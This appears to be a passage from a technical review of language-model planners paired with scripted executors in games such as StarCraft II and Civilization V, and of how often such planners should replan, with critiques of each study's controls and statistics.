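### Four arms for a fair test

Dividing the credit takes one more agent than measuring the cost of delay, because the executor must also play under a simple rule. A researcher would run four versions, or *arms*, on the same tasks:

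1. The language model picks every atomic action, with no executor.
2. The executor runs alone and follows its default command throughout.
3. The executor takes its commands from a simple hand-written rule, such as "build a second base at 19 workers".
4. The executor takes its commands from the language-model planner. This is the full system.

The last three arms need the same executor, the same list of commands and the same information about the game. All four need the same starting positions and a clock that keeps running, because pausing it would inflate the scores of the first and last arms.

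With *S*₁ to *S*₄ as the four scores, the gain of the full system over pure prompting splits into three parts:

*S*₄ − *S*₁ = (*S*₂ − *S*₁) + (*S*₃ − *S*₂) + (*S*₄ − *S*₃)

The first part is what the executor achieves by itself, and the second is what comes from changing commands at sensible moments. Only *S*₄ − *S*₃ requires a language model. These scores for three imaginary games are invented:

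| Arm (invented scores) | Game A | Game B | Game C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Model picks every action | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2. Executor, default command | 55 | 20 | 20 |
| 3. Executor, simple rule | 58 | 58 | 30 |
| 4. Full system | 60 | 60 | 60 |

A study that ran only the first and last arms would report the same 50-point gain in all three games, although the planner contributed 2 of those points in games A and B and 30 in game C. Adding the second arm would show that the script produced nearly all of the gain in game A, but distinguishing B from C also requires the third arm. Without the first arm, the study could not show whether a game needed an executor at all, since a fast model might have scored 60 alone.

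The planner's share also depends on how good the rule is, so a researcher may be tempted to write a weak rule to increase the share. Using a rule that someone else wrote for another purpose, such as the game's computer player, removes that temptation.

The cooking studies ran some of these conditions. Liu and colleagues removed each part of Hierarchical Language Agent in turn but never ran the script without a model. The agents compared with DPT-Agent also sent their orders to a script.

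### JEV-Star: a planner above a decision model

The built-in opponent in StarCraft II has ten levels. The first seven don't cheat, but level 8 can see more of the game than a player is allowed to. The three-layer agent in *JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) beat level 7. GPT-6 Astra sets goals, the decision model Jev picks commands, and ordinary game code carries them out. The agent plays the Protoss race against Zerg, and the game keeps running while both models work.

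A plan takes effect like this:

1. About once a minute of game time, or after an important event, GPT-6 reads a summary of the game and its previous plan.
2. It answers after about 28 seconds (the median). The plan sets targets for workers and bases, production priorities, minerals to hold in reserve, and whether the army should attack.
3. Code checks the plan. If the answer is late or invalid, the old plan stays in force.
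4. Jev receives the plan as text, and the code enforces parts of it. If the plan reserves minerals for a new base, for example, the code can remove lower-priority purchases from Jev's list of options, except in an emergency.
5. Jev picks one command from the list, at most once a second, with a median latency of 0.42 seconds.

| Controller | Opponent's level | Result | Game time |
|---|---|---|---|
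| Jev alone | 2 | No winner at the time limit | 20:00 |
| Jev with GPT-6 | 5 | Win | 13:28 |
| Jev with GPT-6 | 6 | Win | 10:49 |
| Jev with GPT-6 | 7 | Win | 12:48 |
| Jev with GPT-6 | 7 | Win | 15:55 |
| Jev with GPT-6 | 8 | Loss | 10:14 |

The logs are convincing evidence of what went wrong when Jev played alone. A new base costs 400 minerals, and the code offers only commands that the agent can currently afford. Jev kept buying cheaper things, so its balance never rose above 335 and the option to build a base never appeared. It ended with 68 workers crowded onto one base. Five times, it also ordered a retreat within two seconds of ordering an attack.

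In the first level 7 game, a plan at 1:34 called for a second base at around 19 workers. The code held back other spending, the balance reached 400 at 2:56, and Jev chose the base in 391 milliseconds. In the four wins, Jev never called off an attack within two seconds.

It is much harder to say how much the plans contributed. Jev played one full game without the planner, against a far easier opponent than the combined system faced. Ma, Zhao and colleagues had also improved the descriptions of the options and the handling of orders by the time they ran the combined system. The options differed too. Sentries, a support unit, were on Jev's list 58 times in the game it played alone, and Jev chose them 17 times, but they were never on the list in the combined system's wins. Ma, Zhao and colleagues state that their comparison does not isolate the planner's contribution.

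The experiment lacks a comparison arm that replaces the planner with fixed rules. One line of code that reserves 400 minerals once the agent has 19 workers would fix Jev's worst failure. The four wins also opened in nearly the same way, with each agent ordering a Cybernetics Core, a key early building, between 2:01 and 2:09 and a second base between 2:39 and 2:57. A fixed build order could have produced most of that opening. Later choices varied more, with advanced Colossus walkers in two games and High Templars, which are spellcasters, in another, so the planner may have contributed more there.

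The planner's contribution to the score also matters for cost. Model fees averaged $3.71 per winning game, of which GPT-6 accounted for $3.56.

As a next step, Ma, Zhao and colleagues propose running the same code on the same random seeds with the planner on and off, and then testing the mineral reserve and the army's commitment separately. Four games would not be enough. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between win rates *p*₃ and *p*₄ at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs roughly

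*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₃(1 − *p*₃) + *p*₄(1 − *p*₄)] / (*p*₄ − *p*₃)²

games. If a rule won 30% of the time and the planner 70%, about 21 games per arm would do. If the figures were 50% and 60%, each arm would need about 380, which for the full system means nearly 90 hours of live play and $1,400.

The researchers also compared the two controllers in small battles, with each controller fighting three times on each of 35 maps. In these battles, every unit receives its own list of moves and targets, and the game waits until Jev has chosen for the whole team. The share of enemy units destroyed rose from 16.50% to 37.69%, and wins rose from 3 to 7 out of 105.

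The extra wins could easily be luck. Enemy losses rose on 25 maps and fell on only three, which is much harder to attribute to luck, though the improved interface may explain part of the rise. GPT-6 also wrote only one plan per map and reused it for all three fights, so in the battles it mostly supplied Jev with fixed instructions rather than planning live.

The plans did not fix some faults. Medical units often tried to heal a soldier whom another unit was already healing. In 378 later decisions where such a unit could have picked someone else, Jev chose the same soldier again 243 times. A few lines of code that reserve each patient for one healer would probably help more than a better plan.

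### What a script achieves under simple orders

The agent that Ma, Zhao and colleagues use for comparison is almost three years old. *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* (Ma, Mi and colleagues, 2023) introduced it along with TextStarCraft II, which turns the game into text and accepts orders such as "train a Stalker" (a ranged Protoss soldier). Scripts choose where buildings go and which targets soldiers attack, so the model never controls a unit directly. To keep up with the game, the agent condenses several observations into one summary and takes several orders from each of the model's answers.

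GPT-4-Turbo won 12 of 20 games against level 5, GPT-3.5 won 11, and Claude 2.1 won 3. Ma, Mi and colleagues then trained small models on the records of GPT-3.5's games. One with 1.8 billion parameters won 8 of 20 and one with 7 billion won 9, although the trained models mostly mass-produced Stalkers. A fixed rule that always builds Stalkers might also come close to GPT-4-Turbo's score, but nobody tested one. The scripts still needed suitable orders to win, since a version of Llama 2 trained on the same records and using the same scripts won only 1 game of 20.

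A later study came nearer to testing a rule. In *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning*, Wu and Hu (2026) argue that language models drift in long games, making decisions that suit the moment but don't add up to a strategy. Their agent, EpicStar, relies on records of past victories by a rule-based bot that used no language model. The bot played 20 games against levels 6 and 7, and Wu and Hu kept 4,592 recorded moments from five games it won.

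During a new game, EpicStar works as follows:

1. It looks up the moments recorded at the same time on the game clock.
2. It ranks them by how closely their units, buildings and resources match the current ones.
3. It takes the action that the bot took in the closest match.
4. At intervals, it asks a language model for further actions and uses them when the recorded action is to do nothing.

Wu and Hu also ran a version without the fourth step, which contains the only model call in their published algorithm. This version in effect only looks up a bot's old decisions. The EpicStar win rates in the table are based on 40 games at each level. The TextStarCraft II win rates come from the earlier study, which ran 20 games per model at level 5.

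| Agent | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|
| EpicStar, recorded actions only | 60% | 17.5% |
| EpicStar with GPT-4o-mini | 67.5% | 30% |
| TextStarCraft II agent with GPT-3.5 | 55% | 8.3% |
| TextStarCraft II agent with GPT-4-Turbo | 60% | not tested |

The lookup table matched GPT-4-Turbo at level 5 and won twice as often as GPT-3.5 at level 6. Adding a language model to the table produced 3 more wins in 40 at level 5 and 5 more at level 6, and either gain could be due to chance. These results suggest that most of the score came from something other than the model's fresh reasoning at least as strongly as they support Wu and Hu's conclusion that this reasoning helps.

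The comparison with TextStarCraft II is loose because Wu and Hu used newer maps and removed some routines from the scripts for attack and defence. Their title also claims more than their evidence supports today, because they ran their tests in early 2025 with models no newer than GPT-4o and infer drift mainly from win rates.

### A language model as the executor

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) object in *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* that TextStarCraft II simplified the game by leaving unit control to scripts. In their agent, StarEvolve, language models both plan and execute. A planner writes commands such as "train one Stalker at Gateway 273", and an executor translates each command into a low-level order with the right unit numbers. A *verifier* checks the work of both and sends back mistakes for correction. Workers still gather resources automatically.

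Shen and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in every role and removed the planner, the verifiers or both. Each version played 60 games against the strongest opponent that does not cheat.

| Wins in 60 games | With verifiers | Without verifiers |
|---|---|---|
| With planner | 33 | 22 |
| Without planner | 24 | 1 |

The planner added 9 wins when the verifiers were present and 21 when they were not. No single number therefore describes what this planner is worth, because it and the verifiers partly make up for each other's absence. The 9-win gain is also small enough that chance might explain it. (The paper's text gives the version without a planner "a 15% win rate", but its table has a 15-point drop, from 55% to 40%.)

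The experiment has no arm with a hand-written executor, so it shows only that a planner helps when a small model controls the units. Even here, people wrote some of the strategy, because the planner's prompt and its verifier draw on a list of expert rules, such as building a Pylon, which allows a larger army, when supply runs low. In a Protoss example, one rule is to start building soldiers by 2:30 because the enemy will attack in force at the three-minute mark. A program that follows this list without a planner could serve as a third arm.

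Shen and colleagues also compare StarEvolve directly with TextStarCraft II, and report 85% wins at the higher difficulty against 8.33% for GPT-3.5. The two figures seem to come from different opponents, since Shen and colleagues call this difficulty level 7, whereas Wu and Hu, as well as Ma, Zhao and colleagues, report the 8.33% at level 6. If so, the comparison understates StarEvolve's lead. It still doesn't show what produced the lead, because the models, prompts and unit control methods all differ.

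### Three agents on one interface

Kim and colleagues removed many of these differences in *RTSGAMEBENCH*. They rebuilt the TextStarCraft II agent, SwarmBrain and a third StarCraft agent, LLM-PySC2, for the strategy game Beyond All Reason. They gave these three agents and their own group-based agent the same observations and the same model, Gemini 3.7 Flash. Each agent played 30 duels against the game's built-in computer player at each of three difficulty levels.

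| Agent | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextStarCraft II agent | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| LLM-PySC2 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| SwarmBrain | 80% | 23% | 13% |
| Group-based agent | 100% | 43% | 30% |
| People, same interface (10 games) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With the same planner model, win rates at level 1 ranged from 17% to 100% across agents, so the rest of the agent matters a great deal. The TextStarCraft II agent, which can only command its whole army at once, came last. The group-based agent also won less often when parts of it were removed. At level 2, the full agent won 13 of 30 duels. It won 2 when it could not give orders to groups, 4 when it could order groups but not queue follow-up orders, and 6 without its memory.

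The choice of planning model also matters. Kim and colleagues tested eight models in the group-based agent, and their level 1 win rates ranged from 20% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 100% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The game's automation was the same for all of them, so the better planners clearly contributed to their win rates. This is stronger evidence for planners than any of the StarCraft results, though the game pauses during each call, so slower models aren't penalized for their latency.

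Kim and colleagues did not run a script in the agent's place, but the agent's opponent, the game's built-in computer player, gives a rough baseline because it would win about half its duels against a copy of itself. The best language-model agent won 30% of its duels at level 3, so a developer who wanted only to win at that level would do better to use the built-in player. At level 1 the same agent won every duel.

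### The game's own AI as the control

*Vox Deorum* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) contains the control that the other studies lack. It uses Civilization V, a game in which each player builds an empire over hundreds of turns, with Vox Populi, a popular modification that has a much improved computer player. The strategic half of that player decides what the empire should aim for, and the tactical half moves units, picks targets and decides what cities build.

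The researchers replaced only the strategic half with a language model. Once per turn, the model reads a summary of the game and chooses the type of victory to aim for, economic and military priorities, the next technology, the next social policy and how the empire conducts diplomacy. Most of these choices change weights in the tactical half's search routines. A defensive strategy, for instance, gives more weight to protecting the homeland. The model chooses from the same strategies as the code it replaced.

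The game is turn-based, and the model plans during the other players' turns. Delay therefore doesn't hurt its score, so the experiment tests only whether the planner contributes to it.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues ran 2,327 complete four-player games. In every game, three of the players were the standard computer player. The fourth was either the same computer player, unmodified, or a player whose strategy was set by one of two open models.

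| Who sets the fourth player's strategy | Games | Change in win rate | Change in relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The game's own code | 919 | (baseline) | (baseline) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 983 | −2.7 points (*p* = 0.18) | +1.3 points (*p* = 0.37) |
| GLM-4.6 | 425 | −1.6 points (*p* = 0.53) | +1.8 points (*p* = 0.33) |

None of these differences is significant, and the sample is large enough to put an upper limit on the planners' advantage over the code. The reported *p*-value for GPT-OSS-120B implies a 95% interval of roughly −6.5 to +1.3 points, so if the model helped win games at all, it helped very little. GLM-4.6 played fewer games, and its interval is wider, at about −6.7 to +3.5.

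In *Vox Deorum*, the language models' empires survived 97.5% of the time, but the game's own code survived 97.3% of the time with no language model, so the high survival rate came from the tactical half. Without that control, the new design would seem to have greatly improved the language models' survival. Chen, Cheng and colleagues cite CivRealm, an earlier study in which language models played a similar game, Freeciv, without a scripted player beneath them and struggled to survive a full game.

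The study also lacks a control that runs the tactical code under a single fixed strategy. Such a control might help explain why GPT-OSS-120B won about as often as the game's own code despite spending 44 percentage points more of its time pursuing conquest. The two strategists may have been equally good, or the choice of strategy may hardly affect who wins when the same tactical code runs all four empires. In the second case, no planner could add much to the score.

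Both models worked under handicaps that a stronger test would remove. They had a very simple prompt and remembered only their previous decision. They could set the general manner of diplomacy but could not declare war or propose a treaty, so the tactical script could have started wars they had not prepared for. Neither was among the strongest models even in 2025. The result is therefore better evidence of what an ordinary model adds to a good script than of what GPT-6 would add.

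The faults that Chen, Cheng and colleagues describe are also nearly the opposite of the drift that worries Wu and Hu. The game's own code changed strategy about 52 times per 100 turns, compared with 34 for GPT-OSS-120B and 14 for GLM-4.6. The models sometimes switched to a strategy called "WinningWars" while losing, which hastened their defeat.

The planners changed how the game feels to play against, which win rates don't measure. Compared with the game's own code, GPT-OSS-120B's wins were 31.5 percentage points more likely to come from conquest and 23 points less likely to come from culture. Both models also mixed branches of social policy that the code always completes one at a time. A studio that wants varied opponents, or a teammate who can discuss a campaign, might pay for a planner even if it wins no more games than the code.

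## How long a plan should stay in force

Even a planner that usually chooses well can hurt an agent if the executor keeps following a command after the situation has changed. Replanning more often keeps commands more current, but every call costs money, and a new plan can interrupt a good one. A designer has to decide how often to call the planner and when the executor should stop following the last command.

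### A model of plan validity

A short calculation, which is an illustration and not a finding from any study, shows how much latency matters. Suppose that changes that void the current plan, such as an enemy walling off an entrance, arrive at random at an average rate of *r* per second. The plan is still valid *a* seconds after the observation it is based on if no such change has arrived, which has probability exp(−*ra*).

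Suppose also that each planner call takes *L* seconds and that calls run back to back. As in the earlier 40-tick example, each plan is then in force from age *L* to age 2*L*. Averaging over those ages gives

average validity = (1/*L*) ∫ exp(−*ra*) d*a*, from *L* to 2*L* = (exp(−*rL*) − exp(−2*rL*)) / (*rL*)

If one such change arrives every 30 seconds on average, a planner that takes 2 seconds has a valid plan in force about 90.5% of the time, compared with 37.5% for a planner that takes 20 seconds. If a void plan is worth nothing, the slower planner's valid plans would have to be about 2.4 times as good to make up the difference.

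Calling the planner less often costs less than one might expect. If a call starts every *P* seconds, where *P* is at least *L*, then

average validity = exp(−*rL*) × (1 − exp(−*rP*)) / (*rP*)

The first factor is the loss from waiting for the plan, and the second is the loss from reusing it. For a planner that takes 2 seconds, starting it every 10 seconds instead of every 2 lowers validity from 0.905 to 0.80 and cuts the number of calls by 80%.

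An ideal system would call the planner only when a change makes the plan invalid, and restart the call if another such change arrives before the planner answers. If these changes arrive at random at an average rate of *r* per second and the planner takes *L* seconds to answer, the system waits (exp(*rL*) − 1)/*r* seconds on average for a valid plan, which then lasts 1/*r* seconds on average. A valid plan is therefore in force for a share exp(−*rL*) of the time.

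| Latency | Validity, calls back to back | Calls per 30 s | Validity, perfect detector | Calls per 30 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 0.905 | 15 | 0.936 | 1 |
| 4 s | 0.819 | 7.5 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 20 s | 0.375 | 1.5 | 0.513 | 1 |

Perfectly detecting when a plan has become invalid mostly saves planner calls if the planner is fast. If the planner is slow, detection does more to increase the share of time the agent has a valid plan, but the agent still lacks one about half the time. Only a faster planner, or commands that fewer changes would invalidate, would fix that.

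The model treats a plan as either valid or worthless, but real plans often fail only in part. If a customer cancels one of three orders, the steps for the other two are still useful. The model also leaves out the script, which can handle emergencies and so make an invalid plan less harmful. It assumes that an answer has no value until it is complete, although AgileThinker's fast model can use a slow model's unfinished reasoning.

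A plan can also be invalid before it arrives. In the model, this happens to 6% of the 2-second planner's answers and 49% of the 20-second planner's. *Optimal Planning in a Dynamic World* (2026) reports the same problem in route-finding, even though the search takes only milliseconds. On three maps, the route expired before the search finished in 0.6%, 10.8% and 11.1% of cases. An agent that just replans each time can stay at its starting point forever. One remedy is to plan in advance for any starting time, so that the agent has almost no planning left to do when it needs to move.

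### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

AI researchers studied this trade-off long before language models. In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid in which holes appear and disappear. In their version, an agent scores by reaching a hole before it vanishes. They varied how fast the world changed and how many steps of a plan the agent carried out before planning again. A "bold" agent finished its whole plan before planning again, while a "cautious" one reconsidered after every step.

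Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones spent time on deliberation that seldom changed anything. When the world changed quickly, cautious agents tended to do better, because they gave up on holes that had vanished and took advantage of new ones nearby. Kinny and Georgeff also tested agents that kept to a plan until a particular event, such as the target hole disappearing, and these did better than agents that kept to it blindly.

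Later experiments with a fuller version of Tileworld replicated the benefit of commitment but found that it depended heavily on the environment. Theorists defined the ideal as deliberating exactly when doing so would change the agent's intentions. An agent can't know whether it would without deliberating, so practical rules rely on signs that the plan may be out of date.

### Plans with their own cancel conditions

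One way to get such signs is to have the planner write them into the plan. Qiu and Schotten (2026), in *Steins; Gate Drive*, do this for a car on a simulated three-lane motorway. A program predicts several short futures for each possible manoeuvre, including some in which a neighbouring car cuts in or a hazard appears. The language model picks one, and its answer becomes a *forecast* with these parts:

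- an action, and a *horizon*, the time for which the car may reuse the forecast
- conditions that must stay true, such as a gap of at least 12 metres to the car in front
- conditions that cancel the forecast, such as a time to collision below 2 seconds
- a fallback action

Once a second, the program checks whether the forecast has expired or one of its conditions no longer holds. It also computes a *drift score*, which rises when the gap or the time to collision is smaller than predicted, or when the car is in the wrong lane. If the forecast fails any of these checks, the car takes the fallback action and the program asks for a new forecast. Otherwise, a second model call uses the forecast to choose the next action.

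Qiu and Schotten tested GPT-5.4 mini with horizons from 1 to 12 seconds, in ten 20-second runs per setting. They report an "effective lag", the time taken by the two model calls minus the horizon. The third column below adds the horizon back to give the time taken by the calls.

| Horizon | Effective lag | Time taken by the calls | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | +3.07 s | 4.07 s | 73.4 km/h |
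| 2 s | +1.97 s | 3.97 s | 70.2 km/h |
| 4 s | −0.01 s | 3.99 s | 68.7 km/h |
| 8 s | −3.98 s | 4.02 s | 67.1 km/h |
| 12 s | −7.79 s | 4.21 s | 50.0 km/h |

Qiu and Schotten's main result is that the lag reaches zero at a horizon of about 4 seconds. But the calls took about 4 seconds at every setting, so the lag fell only because the formula subtracts a longer horizon. A negative lag means that the forecast was allowed to outlast the calls, not that the forecast was still right. The car's speeds are more informative. They fell slowly as the horizon grew to 8 seconds and sharply beyond that, which Qiu and Schotten attribute to outdated forecasts making the car drive more conservatively.

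The car never crashed at any horizon, but this doesn't show that a 12-second forecast is safe. The same model avoided crashes when it chose every action directly, and ten runs without a crash are compatible with a crash rate of up to 28%. The simulator also seems to have waited for the models, since one with an effective lag of 51 seconds didn't crash in 20-second episodes.

Switching off the drift check did not affect collisions, so Qiu and Schotten conclude that the written conditions keep the car safe. That is plausible, but they did no runs with the conditions switched off.

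### Measuring how stale a plan is

A program can also judge a plan's age by comparing the current scene with the one the planner saw. In *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, where the agent rescues objects from simulated fires, floods and winds, the model lists the objects in the order to fetch them. While the agent works through the list, a program computes

staleness = *λ*ₜ*S*ₜ + *λ*ₐ*S*ₐ + *λ*ₒ*S*ₒ + *λ*ₕ*S*ₕ

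The four *S* terms measure elapsed time, how far the agent has moved, how much the objects have changed and how much the hazard has spread. Each *λ* is a weight. When the weighted sum reaches 0.6, the program discards the list and requests a new one.

The object term gives more weight to valuable objects. An object with value *v* has weight 1 + *βv*, and the term is the changed objects' share of the total weight. One of the fire scenes has two objects worth 5 points and three worth 1. If *β* is 1, their weights are 6, 6, 2, 2 and 2, which total 18. Moving a handbag worth 5 points adds 6/18, or 0.33, to the term, and moving a hairbrush worth 1 point adds 2/18, or 0.11.

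The fires and floods kept spreading while the agent computed. The agent rescued 40% of the available value with cached lists, and 44% when a second model also checked its current action in the background. GPT-3.5 rescued 25% when it chose each action separately.

Part of that gap probably comes from training. The cached planner seems to have used a version of GPT-3.5 trained on 1,000 expert demonstrations, and the same amount of training raised the model that chose each action separately to 35%. If so, caching added about 5 percentage points and the background checks another 4. Models that chose every action also tended to reverse earlier decisions. In one fire, a GPT-5 agent kept switching targets and lost time whenever it turned around.

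*SyncPlan* (You, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to make the same judgement for a whole team. One planner call gives each character a chain of actions, which can include waiting, for example until a teammate arrives. The network takes the current state of the characters and objects involved in the rest of the plan, and how they have changed, and outputs the probability that the team needs a new plan. A separate check triggers replanning when characters are waiting for each other in a circle.

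In Honor of Kings, a five-against-five battle game, SyncPlan with Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 72.1% of its tasks, compared with 68.7% for DPT-Agent with the same model. SyncPlan's margin of error was 7.6 points, so its 3.4-point lead is weak evidence that its plans were better. SyncPlan's relative runtime was about a third of DPT-Agent's, which is a much clearer gain. The paper's headline figure of 86.3% came after You and colleagues also trained the planner.

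A sensitive detector can trigger replanning so often that the agent never finishes a plan. *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026) describes BRACE, a controller that ignores some triggers. It sets a minimum number of steps between planner calls and a minimum time that each new plan stays in force. The agent may then follow a bad plan for a little longer, which is acceptable if a script handles emergencies in the meantime.

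### Several rates, or no planner call at all

Some decisions go out of date faster than others, so a system can also plan at several rates. In TypeGo, the robot controller with precompiled reflexes, one language-model loop checks every two seconds whether the current list of subtasks still makes sense. Another refills the short queue of steps whenever the robot takes one out, so the robot never commits far ahead. To avoid a long pause after a new instruction, a faster model immediately picks a first action. That action matches the eventual plan about 60% of the time.

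Chen and colleagues compared TypeGo with a planner that calls the model after every step and one that writes a complete plan at the start and never revises it. Two of the tasks show the same trade-off as Tileworld:

| Task | TypeGo | New call after every step | One plan at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the hallway; the path is blocked, so report failure | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Find a chair in the hallway and photograph it | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

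The fixed plan couldn't respond to the blocked path. In the other task, it sent the robot to the hallway first, while the two systems that kept replanning often went to inspect chairs already in view. With only ten trials, the difference in that task could be luck, but the difference in the blocked-path task is too large for that.

Some requests don't need the large model. F.A.C.U.L., a voice-controlled teammate for the shooter Arena Breakout: Infinite, first sends each command to a small classifier, which splits it into actions and targets and gives a confidence score. If the score is high, a behaviour tree carries out the command. If it is low, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters reinterprets the command by writing a short program that calls functions in the tree.

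In *F.A.C.U.L*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this on 2,550 commands from real players. The classifier handled 2,148 and passed on the other 402.

| System | Commands interpreted correctly | Commands per second | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 90.8% | 245 | 392 ms |
| Classifier, then language model if unsure | 88.6% | 813 | 470 ms |

The combined system needs far less hardware for the same number of players but takes slightly longer to respond, so it saves money but does not help keep plans up to date. It decides which model interprets a command but does not set how long the teammate should follow it.

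### Better timing or more frequent replanning?

A replanning rule may do better simply because it calls the planner more often. *Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes controls designed to separate the effect of good timing from that of frequent replanning. Its simulated robot pushes a T-shaped block into position, choosing an action ten times a second. The planner is a search program that uses a small trained model to predict where the block will go. The researchers, who are not the group that built DPT-Agent, trained ten versions of the model and tested each on the same 64 tasks.

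Replanning at every step solved an average of 33.7 tasks, and replanning every four steps solved 16.8. The researchers then tried four rules that trigger replanning, for example when the block is not where the plan predicted or when several copies of the model disagree. They compared each rule with two controls:

- A random schedule replans as often as the rule does.
- A borrowed schedule replans at the steps the rule chose on a different task, so it matches the rule's frequency at each stage of a task but ignores what is happening in the current one.

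No rule clearly beat the random schedule at the settings chosen in advance, although some did at more sensitive settings. No rule clearly beat the borrowed schedule at any setting. Much of the rules' advantage over random timing came from replanning more at the start of a task, which a fixed timetable could also do.

More thinking could also replace more frequent planning. When the planner did four times as much search but replanned only every four steps, it used the same computation as replanning every step and solved 34.2 tasks. But the simulation applied each plan instantly, whereas a language model that thinks four times as long delivers its plan later, so the plan is older when it takes effect.

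Timing can still matter. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work by Bøhn and colleagues on a simulated pendulum, in which a fixed interval with the same computation had a 35% higher cost than a learned trigger. The closest equivalent for a language-model planner comes from driving. Ang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ASSCG*, started with a system in which a fast planner steers the car in every frame, a tenth of a second, while a 13-billion-parameter language model supplies guidance. They added a small network, the *gate*, that makes one of three choices in each frame:

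- **Query** calls the language model and stores the new guidance.
- **Cache** reuses the stored guidance.
- **Drop** ignores the guidance, so the fast planner drives alone.

The gate bases its choice on the scene, how closely the scene matches the stored guidance, and the time since the last query. Ang and colleagues first ran each training scene with several fixed intervals between queries and trained the gate to copy the best one. They then improved its choices with reinforcement learning, using a small penalty for each query. The table shows scores out of 100 on a set of difficult driving scenes.

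| Use of the language model | Score | Computing time per frame |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 62.05 | not reported |
| Random mix of the three choices, in the gate's proportions | 62.79 | not reported |
| Once, at the start | 63.71 | not reported |
| Every five frames | 64.27 | 0.32 s |
| Every frame | 65.00 | 0.80 s |
| Gate without the "drop" choice | 66.71 | not reported |
| Gate | 67.28 | 0.32 s |

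The gate queried the model every 5.3 frames on average, about as often as the fixed five-frame interval, and scored 3 points higher. It also beat querying in every frame. The model's guidance evidently hurt performance in some situations, and being able to drop it added about 0.6 points. Querying more often didn't raise the gate's score. With a smaller penalty, it queried every 1.9 frames and scored 67.25, while with a larger one it queried every 8.3 frames and scored 65.61.

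Among fixed schedules, it was best to replan every frame behind a long vehicle, every 50 frames when crossing at traffic lights, and never in fast bends. Averaging the best fixed score for each of the 14 types of scene gives about 66.6, which reduces the gate's lead from 3 points to about 0.7. That average overstates how well fixed schedules perform, because Ang and colleagues chose them on the test scenes, but it suggests that much of the gate's benefit comes from knowing what kind of scene the car is in.

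The main scores seem to exclude the time the language model takes to answer. When Ang and colleagues delayed every answer by three frames, the gate's score fell only to 66.76. But three frames last 0.3 seconds and a query takes about 0.8, so the score might fall further in real time.

### Comparisons with a fixed interval

A test that compares a timing rule with calling the model before every action, or only once at the start, is weak because the number of calls differs so much. A fairer test compares the rule with calling the model at a fixed interval, chosen so that both use about the same number of calls.

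| Rule | Fixed-interval test? | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Replan on events in Tileworld (Kinny and Georgeff) | Yes, though not matched for the number of calls | Agents that keep to a plan for different lengths of time |
| Triggers for pushing a block (Zhang and colleagues) | Yes | Fixed intervals, random schedules and borrowed schedules |
| Query, cache or drop (Ang and colleagues) | Yes | A five-frame interval at the same computing cost |
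| Forecasts with cancel conditions (Qiu and Schotten) | No | The model choosing every action; different horizons with the conditions always on |
| Staleness score (*Reflex First, Reflect Later*) | No | Models choosing every action |
| Several planning rates (Chen and colleagues) | No | A call after every step; one plan at the start |
| Simple commands to a classifier (Wei and colleagues) | Does not apply, since players decide when to speak | Either model alone |

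Among the rules for language-model planners in the table, only the driving gate was compared with fixed-interval querying at matched cost. Ang and colleagues did not test a schedule of query times borrowed from another drive, so some of the gate's lead may come from querying more at certain points in a drive, which a timetable could also do.
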